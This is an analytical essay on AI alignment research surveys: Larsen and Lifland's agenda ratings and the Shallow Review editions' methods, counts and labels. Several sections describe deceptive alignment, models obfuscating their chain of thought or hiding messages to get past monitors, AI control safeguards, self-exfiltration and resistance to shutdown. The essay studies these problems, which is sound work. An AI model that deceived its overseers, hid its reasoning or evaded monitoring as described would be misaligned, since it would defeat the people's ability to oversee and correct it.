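Larsen's view of power-seeking tests depends almost entirely on takeoff speed. He puts the chance of a fast jump in capabilities at 70%, which leaves a 30% chance that they grow slowly enough for the tests to give a useful warning. For a reader who thinks a fast jump is only 30% likely, the chance of a useful warning is 70%. The main obstacle is then whether companies would slow down because of a test result, which Larsen is also unsure about. He says it would be hugely valuable if they did, so the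 agenda looks promising to anyone who trusts companies to respond or expects governments to make them. Lifland was very excited about the tests because he wanted to know how well the models of the time understood their own situation, and because he thought examples of models seeking power might convince other machine learning researchers. Both benefits would come before takeoff, so its speed matters much less to him.

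Larsen's verdict on Redwood's adversarial training depends more on the assumption of deception. Suppose a system has no hidden goals and fails once in a trillion decisions. If it makes a billion decisions a day, it will fail about once every thousand days, and developers can weigh that rate against the harm each failure does. If the system is deceptive, the rate is of little use, because the system may behave well until it finds a case where misbehaving serves its goals. Without the assumption of deception, a technique that Larsen thought would break therefore becomes ordinary, useful engineering. Part of his objection remains, since an honest system may also fail more often in situations very unlike its training.

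### Ought's three percentages

The most explicit calculation in the survey concerns Ought, an organisation of about ten people that made Elicit, an AI research assistant. Lifland had worked there and wrote the only opinion in its entry. He was fairly optimistic about Ought's aim of helping alignment and governance researchers reason better. Ought also wanted developers to supervise a system's process instead of its outcomes. For example, people might check which medical studies an assistant selects and how it reads each one, instead of rewarding it when they like its final answer. The assistant would then gain nothing from reaching that answer by a clever route that nobody understands.

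Lifland thought this second hope required three things in a row. Process-based systems would have to compete with ordinary training all the way to AGI, which he gave 10%. They would also have to be substantially more aligned while being as capable, which he gave 3%. Finally, Ought would have to build AGI itself or strongly influence whoever does, which he gave 1%. He meant each figure to be conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded, so the chance of all three is

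0.10 × 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.00003, or 0.003%.

He valued this at $17 million to $167 million, using a proposed price for reducing existential risk and assuming a 50% risk from AI. The table shows the effect of tripling his guesses, and the order in which they are tripled doesn't matter.

| Guesses | Competitive | Much better aligned | Ought decisive | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland's | 10% | 3% | 1% | 0.003% |
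| One factor tripled | 30% | 3% | 1% | 0.009% |
| Two factors tripled | 30% | 9% | 1% | 0.027% |
| All three tripled | 30% | 9% | 3% | 0.081% |

Tripling all three guesses multiplies the result by 27, making the value roughly $460 million to $4.5 billion. Dividing all three by three gives about 0.0001%, worth roughly $0.6 million to $6 million. Lifland says he made these guesses off the cuff, and hardly anyone can tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance that way. The errors may not cancel out, since someone sceptical of an approach will probably guess low at every step.

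The conditions are also hard to apply. The 1% is supposed to describe a world in which process-based systems have turned out to be as capable as others and much better aligned. In that world, every AI company would have a strong reason to use them, and Ought, having argued for them for years, would have a good chance of being heard. A 1% chance sounds more like Ought's prospects as they looked in 2022. Companies might also adopt the method without Ought's help. The first two factors alone give 0.3%, a hundred times the final figure, and 0.3% is the better estimate for rating the agenda rather than the organisation.

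The calculation also counts process-based supervision only if it prevents a catastrophe, although Lifland grants that it might help a bit. He did not do this calculation for any other agenda, so there is nothing to compare Ought's 0.003% with. Larsen's doubts about ELK, one of his favourite agendas, could be turned into a similar calculation with four steps: a reporter is possible, researchers can build it, it survives training against its own warnings, and it doesn't side with the model. Giving each step an invented 30% and multiplying by Ought's 1% for influence over whoever builds AGI yields about 0.008%, less than three times Ought's figure.

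Estimating an outcome's probability by multiplying the probabilities of the steps it requires tends to give a low number. In *Eli Lifland on Navigating the AI Alignment Landscape*, an interview that Ozzie Gooen recorded after ChatGPT came out, Lifland describes how Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, multiplied the probabilities of several conditions to estimate the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Carlsmith got 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%. Lifland had arrived at 30% after working through the same report, and he recalled that another reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, was at 70 to 80%. He told Gooen that the final number often isn't of much value, and that the benefit comes from giving other people a framework to build on. The Ought estimate is useful in this way. It is a poor guide to how much money Ought deserved, but it shows which step Lifland doubted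 most, which makes it easy to argue with him about it.

### Where the two authors differ

Larsen and Lifland agree on most verdicts, even though their forecasts are quite different.

| Question | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning scales to AGI | About 95% | Over 80% |
| Time to AGI | Median about 10 years | Median about 25–30 years, with 10–15% within 10 years |
| Existential catastrophe from AI | About 70% | About 45% |
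| Extreme suffering on a vast scale | Under 1%, counting only suffering that agents cause on purpose | About 5% |
| Power-seeking tests | Useful only if takeoff is slow | Very excited, mainly to learn what present models understand |
| Reasoning in natural language | Clear progress, with large gaps | Promising, much more so on short timelines |
| Research on how to do alignment research | Mixed | Somewhat more positive, probably because he expects more time |
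| Shard theory | Promising, and already a useful way to think | Unsure of its core claims, but likes the research it leads to |

Shard theory is an attempt to explain how rewards shape a person's or an AI's values, so that developers could use rewards to teach an AI the values they want.

Larsen gives about a 5% chance that something other than deep learning reaches AGI, and Lifland gives up to 20%, so CIRL could be as much as four times as valuable on Lifland's figures. Lifland also expects AGI to take longer. That makes infra-Bayesianism more promising, because it needs years to connect with real systems, and Lanham's proposal less promising, because it works best if something like the language models of 2022 becomes AGI.

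Larsen used the figures on suffering in his argument about the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works mainly on preventing futures with enormous amounts of suffering. He estimated that existential catastrophe was at least 70 times as likely as such a future, and concluded that preventing the latter wasn't worth prioritising. This holds only if a future of extreme suffering is no more than about 70 times as bad as existential catastrophe. Lifland's figures give a ratio of only nine, and many people would say that such a future is more than nine times as bad as extinction. Lifland was sceptical of the centre's work anyway, though he hadn't engaged with it much. Larsen also objected that this kind of theoretical research is unlikely to get far, which doesn't depend on the ratio.

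### The chart of difficulty and automation

Larsen and Lifland thought that two disagreements explained much of the difference between approaches, and they charted organisations on both. The first is how hard alignment is, which they approximated by how likely an organisation's leaders think a catastrophe is. The second is how promising it is to automate alignment research rather than have people solve the problem directly. They placed each organisation at roughly the median view of its leaders, guessing where they had to.

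People still disagreed strongly about the automation axis when Gooen interviewed Lifland. According to Lifland, the researcher Richard Ngo regards using AI on alignment as part of doing alignment research, and thinks people are pretty much doomed if it can't be done. The MIRI view is that trying to align one AI with another is about the most dangerous thing you can do with an AI. On this view, tools like Elicit may save a researcher some time searching for papers, but that isn't what holds the research up, and an AI that could supply the missing ideas about how minds work would already be dangerous.

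Conjecture, a London company, thought alignment was very hard but put a lot of faith in using language models to speed up alignment research. Larsen was very excited about this plan, though he disliked a similar one from OpenAI. He explains in a footnote that Conjecture wanted a model that only predicts text and has no goals of its own, while OpenAI's methods would produce agents that pursue goals and might seek power to achieve them. He thought a GPT-6 trained by reinforcement learning would be a lot more dangerous than one trained only to predict text. The chart can't show this distinction because its automation axis has one scale for both kinds of model.

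Takeoff speed affects both axes, since a fast takeoff makes alignment harder and leaves less time for AI systems to help. According to *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a later overview, the plan to use weaker AI systems to align smarter ones depends on a slow enough takeoff and enough coordination. Even then, developers may be unsure whether the result is safe to release. Lifland takes a middle position. He thinks there's a good chance that alignment needs a new conceptual insight, but he isn't sure people have time to find it unaided. He would start with experiments on present systems, use AI to help align stronger AI, and look for the insight later with much better AI assistants.

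The difficulty axis is also flawed because it relies on the probability of catastrophe, which depends partly on politics. Critch, for instance, could think a catastrophe very likely because companies race one another, yet find the technical problem of aligning one system quite manageable. The chart would still show him as thinking alignment is hard.

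## Which agendas the shallow reviews include and which they miss

Unlike Larsen and Lifland, the shallow reviewers give no opinions and try to list everyone, so their most important judgement is what to include. An agenda may be missing because nobody is working on it, the team missed it, or the team left it out on purpose. The likely reason depends on how the team compiled that edition, and its method changed a great deal between 2023 and 2025.

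### From hearsay to a scraper

In 2023 Leech included an agenda if he had heard of it and at least one person had recently worked on it. This was a low bar, and one entry covers only Rubi Hudson, who had $33,200 to study how to stop a predictive AI from manipulating events to make its predictions come true. Leech may have missed agendas he hadn't heard of, since he wrote that he doesn't go to parties and was probably a couple of months behind. He left out governance and advocacy because he thought they got attention anyway, and he didn't look for work by ordinary academics who don't call it alignment. More than twenty people helped him with comments, but he still expected the post to contain more than ten false claims and encouraged readers to point them out.

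The 2024 team began with that list. They moved any agenda with no public output that year to a separate section near the end, and put those they knew were inactive in the graveyard. To find new agendas, they scraped every post on the Alignment Forum and reviewed the top 100 by novelty and karma, a score based on readers' votes. They also searched machine learning conferences and arXiv, the site where most researchers in the field post their papers. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* describes the inclusion criterion as "vibes", meaning whether a piece of work seemed relevant to the team. They sometimes applied this generously. For example, Cavendish Labs got an entry with a question mark in place of both its summary and its theory of change.

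For the 2025 edition, Arb Research searched much more systematically, covering 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025. It collected every arXiv paper whose title or abstract mentions "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability", a competing term that some academics prefer. It added all papers by about 120 safety researchers, every post on the Alignment Forum and every LessWrong post filed under AI. It also searched several conference pages and, less systematically, a year of Twitter.

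The team first gathered links by hand during the year and drafted categories from the previous edition's list. At around 300 links, with the number growing fast, they wrote software to fetch pages and used a language model to extract details, drop irrelevant links and suggest an agenda for each of the rest. They gave the model one simple task at a time and watched the results closely, but the process still left things out systematically. They mention that models tend to skip part of a long, repetitive job, which heavy users call laziness, though they knew of no proper study of it. In the end, people went through every link that the filter had let through and sorted the papers again.

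This manual pass could catch papers that the model had put under the wrong agenda or should have rejected, such as the unrelated papers about aligning sequences that a search for "alignment" also brings in. But it couldn't recover a paper that the filter had already rejected, unless somebody knew of it and added it by hand. The team set the filter conservatively to limit such losses. It also published its code and the roughly 3,300 links it had collected, so anyone who suspects a gap can check whether the search missed a paper or a later step rejected it.

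Ten friends who work in AI safety then read a draft of about 80 pages, and the team asked 50 technical researchers to look quickly at the parts they knew best. Several of the people the team thanks, including Byrnes, Kosoy, Nanda and Wentworth, work on agendas in the list. They are more likely to notice that one of their own papers is missing than that the list omits an approach they have never come across. When a reader of *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* asked how much of it AI had written, the team replied that its members had written all of it. The model's errors should therefore mainly affect which papers appear and where, not the wording.

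### 700 links or 800

Arb Research gives two totals for the links it kept, about 700 and about 800, most likely because they count different things. The 700 are links from the scrape that made it into the review, and the many links the team added by hand could easily bring the total to 800. The output counts beside the entries add up to 826, which is compatible with this explanation. A paper that appears under two entries counts twice, so the number of different works is probably lower.

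Arb Research gives two figures for its initial collection, more than 2,000 scraped links and about 3,300 candidates, without explaining the difference. If 700 survived, the team kept between about a fifth and a third of what it found. Most of the selection therefore happened after the search, in the filter and the manual pass, where the team's idea of what counts as AI safety matters most.

### Why an agenda is an awkward unit

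In 2024 the team called the agenda "an odd unit", and comparing Anthropic's circuits work with iterative alignment shows why. Anthropic could end its circuits work by reassigning one team. The 2025 edition estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents work on iterative alignment "in some sense", mostly in the training teams of large companies. No single decision could end that work, so it seems very unlikely to reach the graveyard, however badly it worked.

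At the other end of the scale, the 2024 edition has an entry for "boundaries", an attempt to define mathematically what separates an agent from its environment, with an estimated staff of half a person. Someone counting entries would give it as much weight as iterative alignment. FAR, which Larsen and Lifland knew as the Fund for Alignment Research, had about 25 people working on robustness, interpretability and several other things, so the team put it under "miscellaneous" because no single agenda fitted.

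An agenda can also continue after its team is dissolved. The 2024 graveyard included only the name of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which Leike and Sutskever had led. A commenter objected that, according to press reports, OpenAI had dissolved the whole team and its central people had left. One of the reviewers replied that others at OpenAI and elsewhere were still pursuing the team's plan to build an automated alignment researcher, and the commenter agreed that the agenda was very much alive. Both were right, but a reader needs the comments as well as the list to find out whether OpenAI gave up on the plan.

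The reviews sort agendas into a tree of broad categories that divide into narrower ones, but a lot of research fits in several places. The 2023 edition was meant to list each piece of work once, yet it listed activation engineering, which steers a model by changing its internal signals while it runs, under both understanding models and controlling them. A commenter asked Leech where he would put an agent that models the world with a Bayesian network (a map of which events make others more likely) and plans with a separate program. Leech chose "galaxy-brained end-to-end solutions" because the idea was ambitious, and added that it could go in various places.

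The 2024 team noticed that a lot of the best work had ended up under "miscellaneous", and concluded that either their categories were wrong or a tree was the wrong structure. One reader suggested a table instead, with the core problems of alignment along one side, so that an agenda could appear in several rows. The 2025 edition kept the tree but let people and papers appear in more than one branch. Its main division is between black-box work, which mostly treats a model as something to train and test from outside, and white-box work, which looks at its internals. The entries on unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, and on lie detectors both cover both kinds of work, but unlearning is under black-box safety and lie detectors are under white-box safety, so somebody who reads only one branch will miss relevant work in the other. The team tried having AI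 build the categories from the papers, but the results weren't very good.

Listing work in more than one place makes it easier to find, but it also means that adding up the names in each branch counts some people more than once. Neel Nanda, for example, is listed under Google DeepMind, lie detectors and the monitoring of concepts inside models.

### What the method misses

The reviews use only public information, and since 2024 they have moved agendas with no public output in the past year to the back. Tamera Lanham's plan to have models reason in readable English, which Larsen had called clear progress, had a full entry in 2023 as an Anthropic project. The 2024 edition lists it only by name, among agendas without public outputs that year, so a reader can't tell whether Anthropic had stopped the work, was continuing it in private or had moved it into another project. The rule can also affect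 agendas that later resume publishing. Paul Christiano's theory team at the Alignment Research Center published nothing in 2023, but Leech kept its entry based on the team's own statement of its aims, and by the next edition it had several public results. Under the 2024 rule, its entry would have moved to the back.

The reviews can also miss early research that nobody is hiding. Arb Research says that it tries to include such work but mostly captures problems that people can already write papers about. It captures emergent misalignment well, for example. Researchers found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, and others could repeat the experiment with new data and new models. The agenda was new in the 2025 edition and already had 17 outputs. Someone still working out which question to ask has nothing for a scraper to find. One commenter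 on the 2024 review told the team that they had left out almost nothing, then described their own unfunded work on the foundations of general intelligence and asked to be added to the spreadsheet.

Small groups also need a manifesto to be included. The 2024 team admitted that organising by agenda excludes exploratory research, or "anything which doesn't have a manifesto". Iterative alignment doesn't have one either, but it is so large that the team included it and wrote a theory of change for it. Nobody does this for a small university group that has an unusual idea but hasn't explained how it would help with advanced AI.

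Academic work on alignment that uses other terms is harder to find. For example, the 2024 team linked to a paper on their subject from ACL, a computational linguistics conference, that cited only the big AI companies from the safety world. Adding "steerability" to the search in 2025 helped with one such term. A paper about getting models to admit when they are unsure, with "calibration" in its abstract and no mention of safety, would still be included only by another route, such as having one of the 120 listed researchers as a co-author. All the search terms are in English, although Arb Research notes that academic safety research is growing in China.

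Some omissions are mistakes. Steven Byrnes studies how the brain produces social instincts, hoping to give a brain-like AGI something similar. He had an entry in 2023 but not in the first version of the 2024 edition, although the team had started from the 2023 list and he had kept publishing. He mentioned this in a comment, and the team put him back. A larger gap in the 2023 edition was that it had an entry on testing whether a company could safely use an untrustworthy model, but none on building the safeguards, such as filters and weaker, trusted models that check its work. Zach Stein-Perlman pointed this out in a comment, and Leech added one. Both topics are now part of AI control, which has 22 outputs in the 2025 edition.

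Such corrections come from people who read the forums where the team publishes. The ACL paper's author probably never saw the review. Comments therefore most improve the list's coverage of work by people who know the team, which was already its strongest part.

The remaining gaps are deliberate. All three editions leave out most policy work, which matters because people and organisations move between technical research and policy. MIRI, whose agenda had shaped much of the early field, had become a governance organisation by 2024. The review listed its agent foundations work in the graveyard and noted that some of the researchers were continuing elsewhere. The exclusion of policy also rules out much of accountability, one of the two areas that Critch rated highest for helping humanity survive. Arb Research excludes security too, so the 2025 edition doesn't show who is working to prevent the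 theft of companies' models.

The scope isn't always easy to predict. Arb Research leaves out misuse and general capability tests, but includes measures of progress towards AGI and tests of what models know about biological and chemical weapons. It probably includes these because safety groups do much of the work on them. Anyone who finds nothing on a topic should check the list of exclusions before concluding that nobody works on it. Arb Research also warns that omission is not strong evidence that a paper or researcher is irrelevant.

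### What the number of links measures

The list has grown much faster than the field, which Arb Research estimates has grown by around 20% a year.

| Edition | Links | Links expected from 20% growth since the last edition |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 200 | – |
| 2024 | About 300 | 240 |
| 2025 | About 800 | 360 |

The 2025 edition has about 500 more links than the 2024 one. The field's estimated 20% growth would account for only 60 of them, and accounting for all 500 would take growth of about 167% in one year. Arb Research doesn't say whether the 20% refers to people, papers or money, so research output might have grown faster. But even a doubling of output would account for only about 300 of the added links.

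Arb Research says it looked harder for the 2025 edition, and the team also widened the scope. The edition added sections on the companies, systems of many AIs, better training data and three narrower topics, with output counts that add up to 177. Some of this was not new to the reviews, since the 2024 edition already covered, under cooperation, some of the work on many AIs. Some of it may also appear twice, once under a company and once under a topic.

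A single agenda's count can rise for the same reasons. If an entry has five outputs one year and twelve the next, the team may just have found more of them. A fair comparison would apply the same procedure to both years. The 2025 code is public, so someone could run it on papers from 2024.

The number of outputs doesn't show which agendas are most promising either. The counts for some entries in the 2025 edition are very uneven.

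| Entry | Outputs listed |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking current models to see what goes wrong) | 57 |
| Sparse coding (splitting a network's activity into features that people can interpret) | 44 |
| AI control | 22 |
| Iterative alignment, during and after a model's initial training | 18 |
| Debate | 6 |
| Brain-like AGI safety, Byrnes's agenda | 6 |
| Scientist AI (a system that predicts and explains but has no goals) | 2 |

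The table's output counts don't measure how much work goes into each agenda. Iterative alignment has three times as many outputs as Byrnes's agenda, but it employs hundreds of people, while the 2024 edition estimated that one person worked on Byrnes's. Companies publish only part of what their training teams do, and the review lists only some of what they publish. The counts also depend on how the review team divides research into agendas. Red-teaming comes first partly because it is a single entry, while the team split interpretability into more than a dozen.

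Some kinds of research also produce papers more easily than others. Red-teamers can attack each new model and publish a successful attack within months. A proof that debate would work for real models could take years and would add one output to the list. If it held up, it would matter more than most of the 57 attacks for aligning systems more capable than people.

The count also gives equal weight to good and bad news about a method. For example, the 2024 entry on activation engineering counts a paper whose title reports that obfuscated activations bypass defences based on a model's internal signals. That paper should probably lower a reader's estimate of the chance that the agenda will scale.

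## How a shallow review entry states promise and doubt

Output counts are weak evidence of whether an agenda will scale, and the shallow reviews give no overall score, so readers have to form a judgement from the rest of the entry. A full entry has a one-sentence summary, a theory of change, the core alignment problems the agenda could help with, a general approach, a target case, some names, an estimated headcount, the funders, any critiques and the outputs. The team spent about one hour on each entry in 2024 and about two in 2025.

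The entry on Simplex in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* describes a tiny interpretability group that uses computational mechanics, which studies what a system has to keep track of to predict the future. It lists two people, $74,000 of announced funding, one core problem and a pessimistic target case, and reports finding no critiques. The theory of change starts with ordinary research, applying computational mechanics to the best current models and finding better ways to detect structure in them. It ends with the hope to "ultimately operationalize safety-relevant phenomena". Only this last step connects the research to safety, and the entry doesn't explain how it would work, so a reader would have to ask Simplex.

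### What each field is worth

The theory of change is the most useful field for judging scalability, because a reader can ask whether each step would still work on a system more capable than the people overseeing it.

An agenda's general approach suggests how it is likely to fail. Arb Research sorts agendas into four approaches. Engineering means repeatedly adjusting a model and looking at its outputs, so it can fail when nobody can tell good outputs from bad ones, as when a rater has an hour to review a huge security audit. Behavioural work studies how outputs depend on inputs, so its results can be misleading if a model behaves differently when it notices a test. Cognitive work tries to understand a model's algorithms, and Larsen thought this would become too hard as models grew. Maths and philosophy supply concepts for the other three, but those concepts may never connect with real systems,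 as Larsen feared for infra-Bayesianism.

Readers can use the names in an entry to find someone to ask, but the headcounts are very rough. The 2025 estimate for Guaranteed-Safe AI is 10 to 100 people. The estimate for iterative alignment roughly halved between 2024 and 2025, probably because the counting method changed. AI companies are unlikely to have halved their training teams. The funders matter a little more. Most of the industry pays for iterative alignment, so companies will keep using it on stronger models whether or not anyone has shown that it scales.

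No field in an entry covers whether an organisation would use a method responsibly. The 2023 edition listed five of Eliezer Yudkowsky's criteria for judging organisations that might build AGI, such as trustworthy command and operational security, but it didn't score any organisation on them, and the 2024 edition dropped them. A team working only from public information could hardly have scored a company's security. But the value of some agendas depends on how organisations behave. Power-seeking tests, for example, are much more useful if companies act on the results, and an entry on such tests doesn't help a reader judge whether they will.

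### Optimistic, pessimistic and worst

The target case is the closest thing in an entry to a scalability rating. Arb Research defines it as the part of the range of possible alignment difficulties that the agenda aims to help with.

In the optimistic case, a model's written reasoning would be faithful, meaning it reflects how the model really reaches its answers, and learning to predict human text would give the model human values. Training would produce no stable mesa-optimisers (optimisers inside a model that have goals of their own). Dangerous capabilities would be harder to produce than alignment, and a model would have short-sighted goals and couldn't easily deceive people on its first try.

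In the worst case, AI systems commonly seek power and are deceptively aligned without any practice at deceiving people. They hide messages in ordinary-looking text, influence how training changes them, exploit computers in ways nobody designed, and coordinate with one another in ways people don't expect. Their deception is also deep, which roughly means that it comes from their general ability to solve problems, so it returns after developers train away one form of it.

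The pessimistic case covers everything in between, from a world where one of the worst-case problems turns up to a world where nearly all of them do. Two agendas with this label may therefore depend on very different assumptions.

The team adapted the scheme from Richard Ngo's three-by-three grid, which sorts research by its approach and by the difficulty it is meant for. The reviews use four approaches, so their version has twelve cells.

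The labels are easy to misread. The easiest case is labelled "optimistic" in the 2025 methods but "average" in the entries. The definition of "average case" describes a world in which at least six favourable things are all true, though readers will probably take the term to mean a typical or likely world. "Average" may come from computer science, where average-case analysis measures how well a method does on typical inputs and worst-case analysis measures how well it does on the hardest ones. "Worst case" marks the most ambitious agendas, which are meant to help even if alignment turns out to be extremely hard, but it is easy to mistake for a bad grade.

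The label shows only which case an agenda is meant to handle. An agenda aimed at the worst case may have almost no chance of working, and one aimed at the average case may work well there but not help at all with systems more capable than people.

### Dalrymple's thirteen problems

David Dalrymple, who posts as davidad, published a list of core safety problems in August 2023 and explained how he hoped to solve them. The reviewers guess which of these problems each agenda would affect if it succeeded. The table shows how many agendas they assigned to each problem on the 2025 edition's website (Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, *Orthodox Problems*, 2025).

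| Problem | What it means | Agendas |
|---|---|---|
| Value is fragile and hard to specify | Small mistakes in describing human values could be catastrophic | 24 |
| Corrigibility is anti-natural | A system with a goal has reasons to resist shutdown or correction | 6 |
| Pivotal processes require dangerous capabilities | Whatever could prevent an AI catastrophe may itself need dangerous AI | 1 |
| Goals misgeneralize out of distribution | Goals learned in training may lead to different behaviour in new situations | 29 |
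| Instrumental convergence | Advanced systems will seek survival and resources whatever their final goals | 8 |
| Pivotal processes likely require incomprehensibly complex plans | People may be unable to check a plan that would solve the problem | 0 |
| Superintelligence can fool human supervisors | It could deceive or manipulate the people watching it | 26 |
| Superintelligence can hack software supervisors | It could break the programs that monitor it | 13 |
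| Humans cannot be first-class parties to a superintelligent value handshake | The gap in intelligence may rule out real negotiation | 3 |
| Humanlike minds or goals are not necessarily safe | People do harm too | 3 |
| Someone else will deploy unsafe superintelligence first | Competition may lead to a release before anyone has solved the problems | 3 |
| A boxed AGI might exfiltrate itself | A contained system could escape through hidden messages or by tricking staff | 8 |
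| Fair, sane pivotal processes | The transition should be fair and not concentrate power | 4 |

Of the table's 128 assignments for about 70 agendas, 79 (62%) go to three problems: goals that generalise badly, supervisors who can be fooled, and values that are hard to specify. Researchers can study milder forms of all three in present models. The two problems about what a pivotal process requires and the one about a value handshake concern much more powerful systems, and together they get four assignments.

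Some of the low counts probably come from how the team assigned problems to agendas. The team didn't assign the problem of plans too complex for people to check to any agenda, even though debate is meant to help people judge arguments they couldn't check alone. The reviewers may have taken the problem to be only about pivotal processes.

The list also reflects one school of thought. The website calls its problems "noncanonical", each belonging to "one particular view of the field", and Dalrymple himself is among the people listed under Guaranteed-Safe AI. A researcher who rejects that view won't see the point of some of the labels. In 2024 the team wrote "this agenda implicitly questions this framing" beside iterative alignment and "none; a barometer for risk" beside capability tests. A reader who counted the problems listed beside each agenda would mistake both remarks for low marks.

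Aiming to solve many problems doesn't make an agenda more promising, because an ambitious agenda will have a long list even if its chance of success is tiny. The entries for Guaranteed-Safe AI and "aligning to the social contract", which would derive an AI's values from idealised civic deliberation, each list five.

### Iterative alignment

The theory of change for iterative alignment is the most openly doubtful in the reviews. The 2024 team wrote it on the companies' behalf and marked it "(imputed)", and the 2025 entry puts it in quotation marks. The theory consists of twelve assumptions, the last introduced with "maybe".

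The first two assumptions are that language models don't seem very dangerous and that they might scale to AGI. The third is that things are "generally smooth", so systems change gradually. The next three are that training creates no mesa-optimisers, that the model learns roughly the same concepts as people, and that it contains no simulated agents, meaning characters it plays so well that they pursue aims of their own. The seventh is that noise from careless, inconsistent raters doesn't stop the model from learning what they want. The eighth is that alignment is a superficial feature, which a little extra training can add. The remaining three are that alignment comes more easily than dangerous capabilities, that first-try deception is hard, and that tuning for good behaviour also removes bad behaviour. The "maybe" is that people can partly see what the model is thinking.

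If the agenda needed all eleven assumptions to be true, and each independently had a 90% chance, the chance of all of them being true would be 0.9^11, or about 31%. At 80% each, it would be about 9%. These estimates are too low because the assumptions overlap. For example, if training never creates a mesa-optimiser, it matters less how hard deception would be.

Smoothness is probably the most important of these assumptions. If abilities grow gradually, developers have a good chance of seeing one of the other assumptions fail in a weak system and responding. An engineer at one of the companies could then argue that the team doesn't have to assume most of the list, because it will find out as it goes whether each assumption holds. If abilities jump, the team has to be right in advance. So a reader who expects smooth progress and visible failures can rate iterative alignment much higher than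 the list of assumptions suggests. A reader who agrees with Soares about the sharp left turn will reject the third assumption and doesn't need to consider the rest.

The target case adds hardly any new information about iterative alignment. The 2024 edition labels the agenda "optimistic-case", and four of the six conditions that define that case (no mesa-optimisers, hard-to-get capabilities, difficult deception and readable thoughts) also appear among the twelve assumptions, either almost word for word or in a looser form. Someone who lowers the rating once for the assumptions and again for the label counts the same doubts twice.

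The paragraph also appears in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's entries on two quite different methods, *Inference-time* (2025) and *Inoculation prompting* (2025). The first covers steering, which changes a model's internal signals or the probabilities of its next words while it runs, without altering the trained network. In inoculation prompting, developers ask for mild misbehaviour during training, so that a model which learns to misbehave a little doesn't become worse in general. This depends on the assumption that misbehaving on request teaches a model something different from misbehaving unprompted. Steering doesn't depend on that assumption, but it could fail because altering the internal signals changes what a model does today without changing what it is trying to do. The shared paragraph mentions neither problem, so it can't help a reader choose between the two methods.

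### Chain-of-thought monitoring

In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or another AI reads the reasoning a model writes before its answer and looks for signs of cheating, deception or scheming. This is close to what Lanham proposed. The 2025 edition lists 17 research outputs for it.

The theory of change begins with a confident claim that the model's written reasoning gives a legible signal of its internal state and intentions, so supervisors can catch misbehaviour before it does damage. The doubt is in the last clause, which makes the plan depend on the reasoning staying faithful and not becoming obfuscated "under optimization pressure".

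Unfaithful reasoning and obfuscated reasoning are separate problems. A model's reasoning is unfaithful if the model reaches its answer in one way and writes down another. Obfuscation can be caused by training. If developers penalise a model whenever its written reasoning mentions cheating, the model can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating or by no longer mentioning it, and training rewards both equally. Larsen had a similar worry about Lanham's proposal in 2022. Faithfulness is mostly a fact about the model, whereas obfuscation depends partly on what developers choose to train on, so they could preserve the method for a while by not training on the written reasoning. They might not do so if readable reasoning made their models slower or less capable.

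Among the other fields, the target case is average, which fits, since the first condition in the definition of the easiest case is that the chain of thought is faithful. The core problems are harder to reconcile with that target. Two of the three that the team assigns are that a superintelligence can hack software supervisors and that a contained AGI might escape through hidden messages. A monitor that reads a stronger model's text looks like a software supervisor that such a model could manipulate, and hidden messages in ordinary text would defeat it. The assignments make sense only because the team made them on the assumption that the agenda succeeds.

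The clearest statement of the doubt is in a separate entry in the 2025 edition, on tests of whether models can hide information or reasoning in what they write. Its theory of change begins with the observation that models able to do this could get past safety monitoring. Supporters of monitoring hedge too. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call it a "fragile" opportunity in the subtitle of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, and they include seven of the thirteen people the review names under the monitoring agenda.

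The entry supports the claim that monitoring is useful for models that still reason in readable language, but it gives no basis for relying on monitoring once they stop.

### Guaranteed-Safe AI

Guaranteed-Safe AI is an attempt to have AI systems produce outputs, such as computer code or control systems, with a mathematical guarantee of safety. A typical proposal has a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification that defines what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks a proof that the output meets the specification according to the world model.

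Arb Research gives two theories of change. One is to find a process for getting outputs people trust from AI systems they don't fully trust. The other is a "gatekeeper", a system that sits between people and a potentially dangerous AI and lets through only actions it can prove are safe. The team adds in brackets that the approach doesn't require anyone to solve ELK but "does require that we solve ontology though".

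Most of the difficulty is in writing the specification. The specification for a program that sorts a list is short, because the output only has to hold the same items in the right order. "Nobody gets hurt" is harder to specify, because someone has to define people and harm in formal terms, and those definitions have to pick out the right things in the world model. The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model leaves out a chemical reaction, the verifier can approve a laboratory plan that poisons the workers, even though the proof contains no mistake.

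The *Guaranteed-Safe AI* entry in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety labels the agenda "Worst Case". The label makes sense because, if a gatekeeper checks proofs and ignores the system's intentions, it doesn't matter how deceptive the system is, so the agenda can also do without ELK. Readers who believe deception is likely should find this attractive, since chain-of-thought monitoring and most of Hubinger's eleven plans require judging what a system is thinking, and here a proof replaces that judgement.

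The outputs show how far the work has to go. They include one benchmark for writing formally verified programs and another for planning by language-model agents, a workshop report, and Quinn Dougherty's post about formal methods and AI safety. Verified programs would support the first theory of change and could be valuable on their own, for instance by making important software much harder to hack. The gatekeeper needs a world model good enough for a powerful system's actions in the real world, and a benchmark for programs is little evidence that anyone can build one. The two theories therefore deserve separate verdicts, but the entry has one label and one list of core problems for both.

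| | Iterative alignment | Chain-of-thought monitoring | Guaranteed-Safe AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target case | Optimistic (2024) | Average | Worst |
| Outputs in 2025 | 18 | 17 | 5 |
| Main condition for scaling | Failures show up gradually and visibly | Reasoning stays readable and honest | People can formalise safety and the relevant part of the world |
| Where the entry states the doubt | Throughout the theory of change | In its last clause | In brackets after it |

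### How reliable the labels are

In the 2024 edition, the team labelled the target case for red-teaming and sparse coding "pessimistic", and for capability tests "optimistic, pessimistic". In 2025 it labelled all three "average". If "average" means the same as "optimistic", the team had decided that red-teaming and sparse coding help only if alignment is fairly easy, and it gave no reason. One such change could be a new judgement, but since three labels changed in the same direction, the reviewers more likely began to use the label differently, so the changes shouldn't be read as bad news about the agendas.

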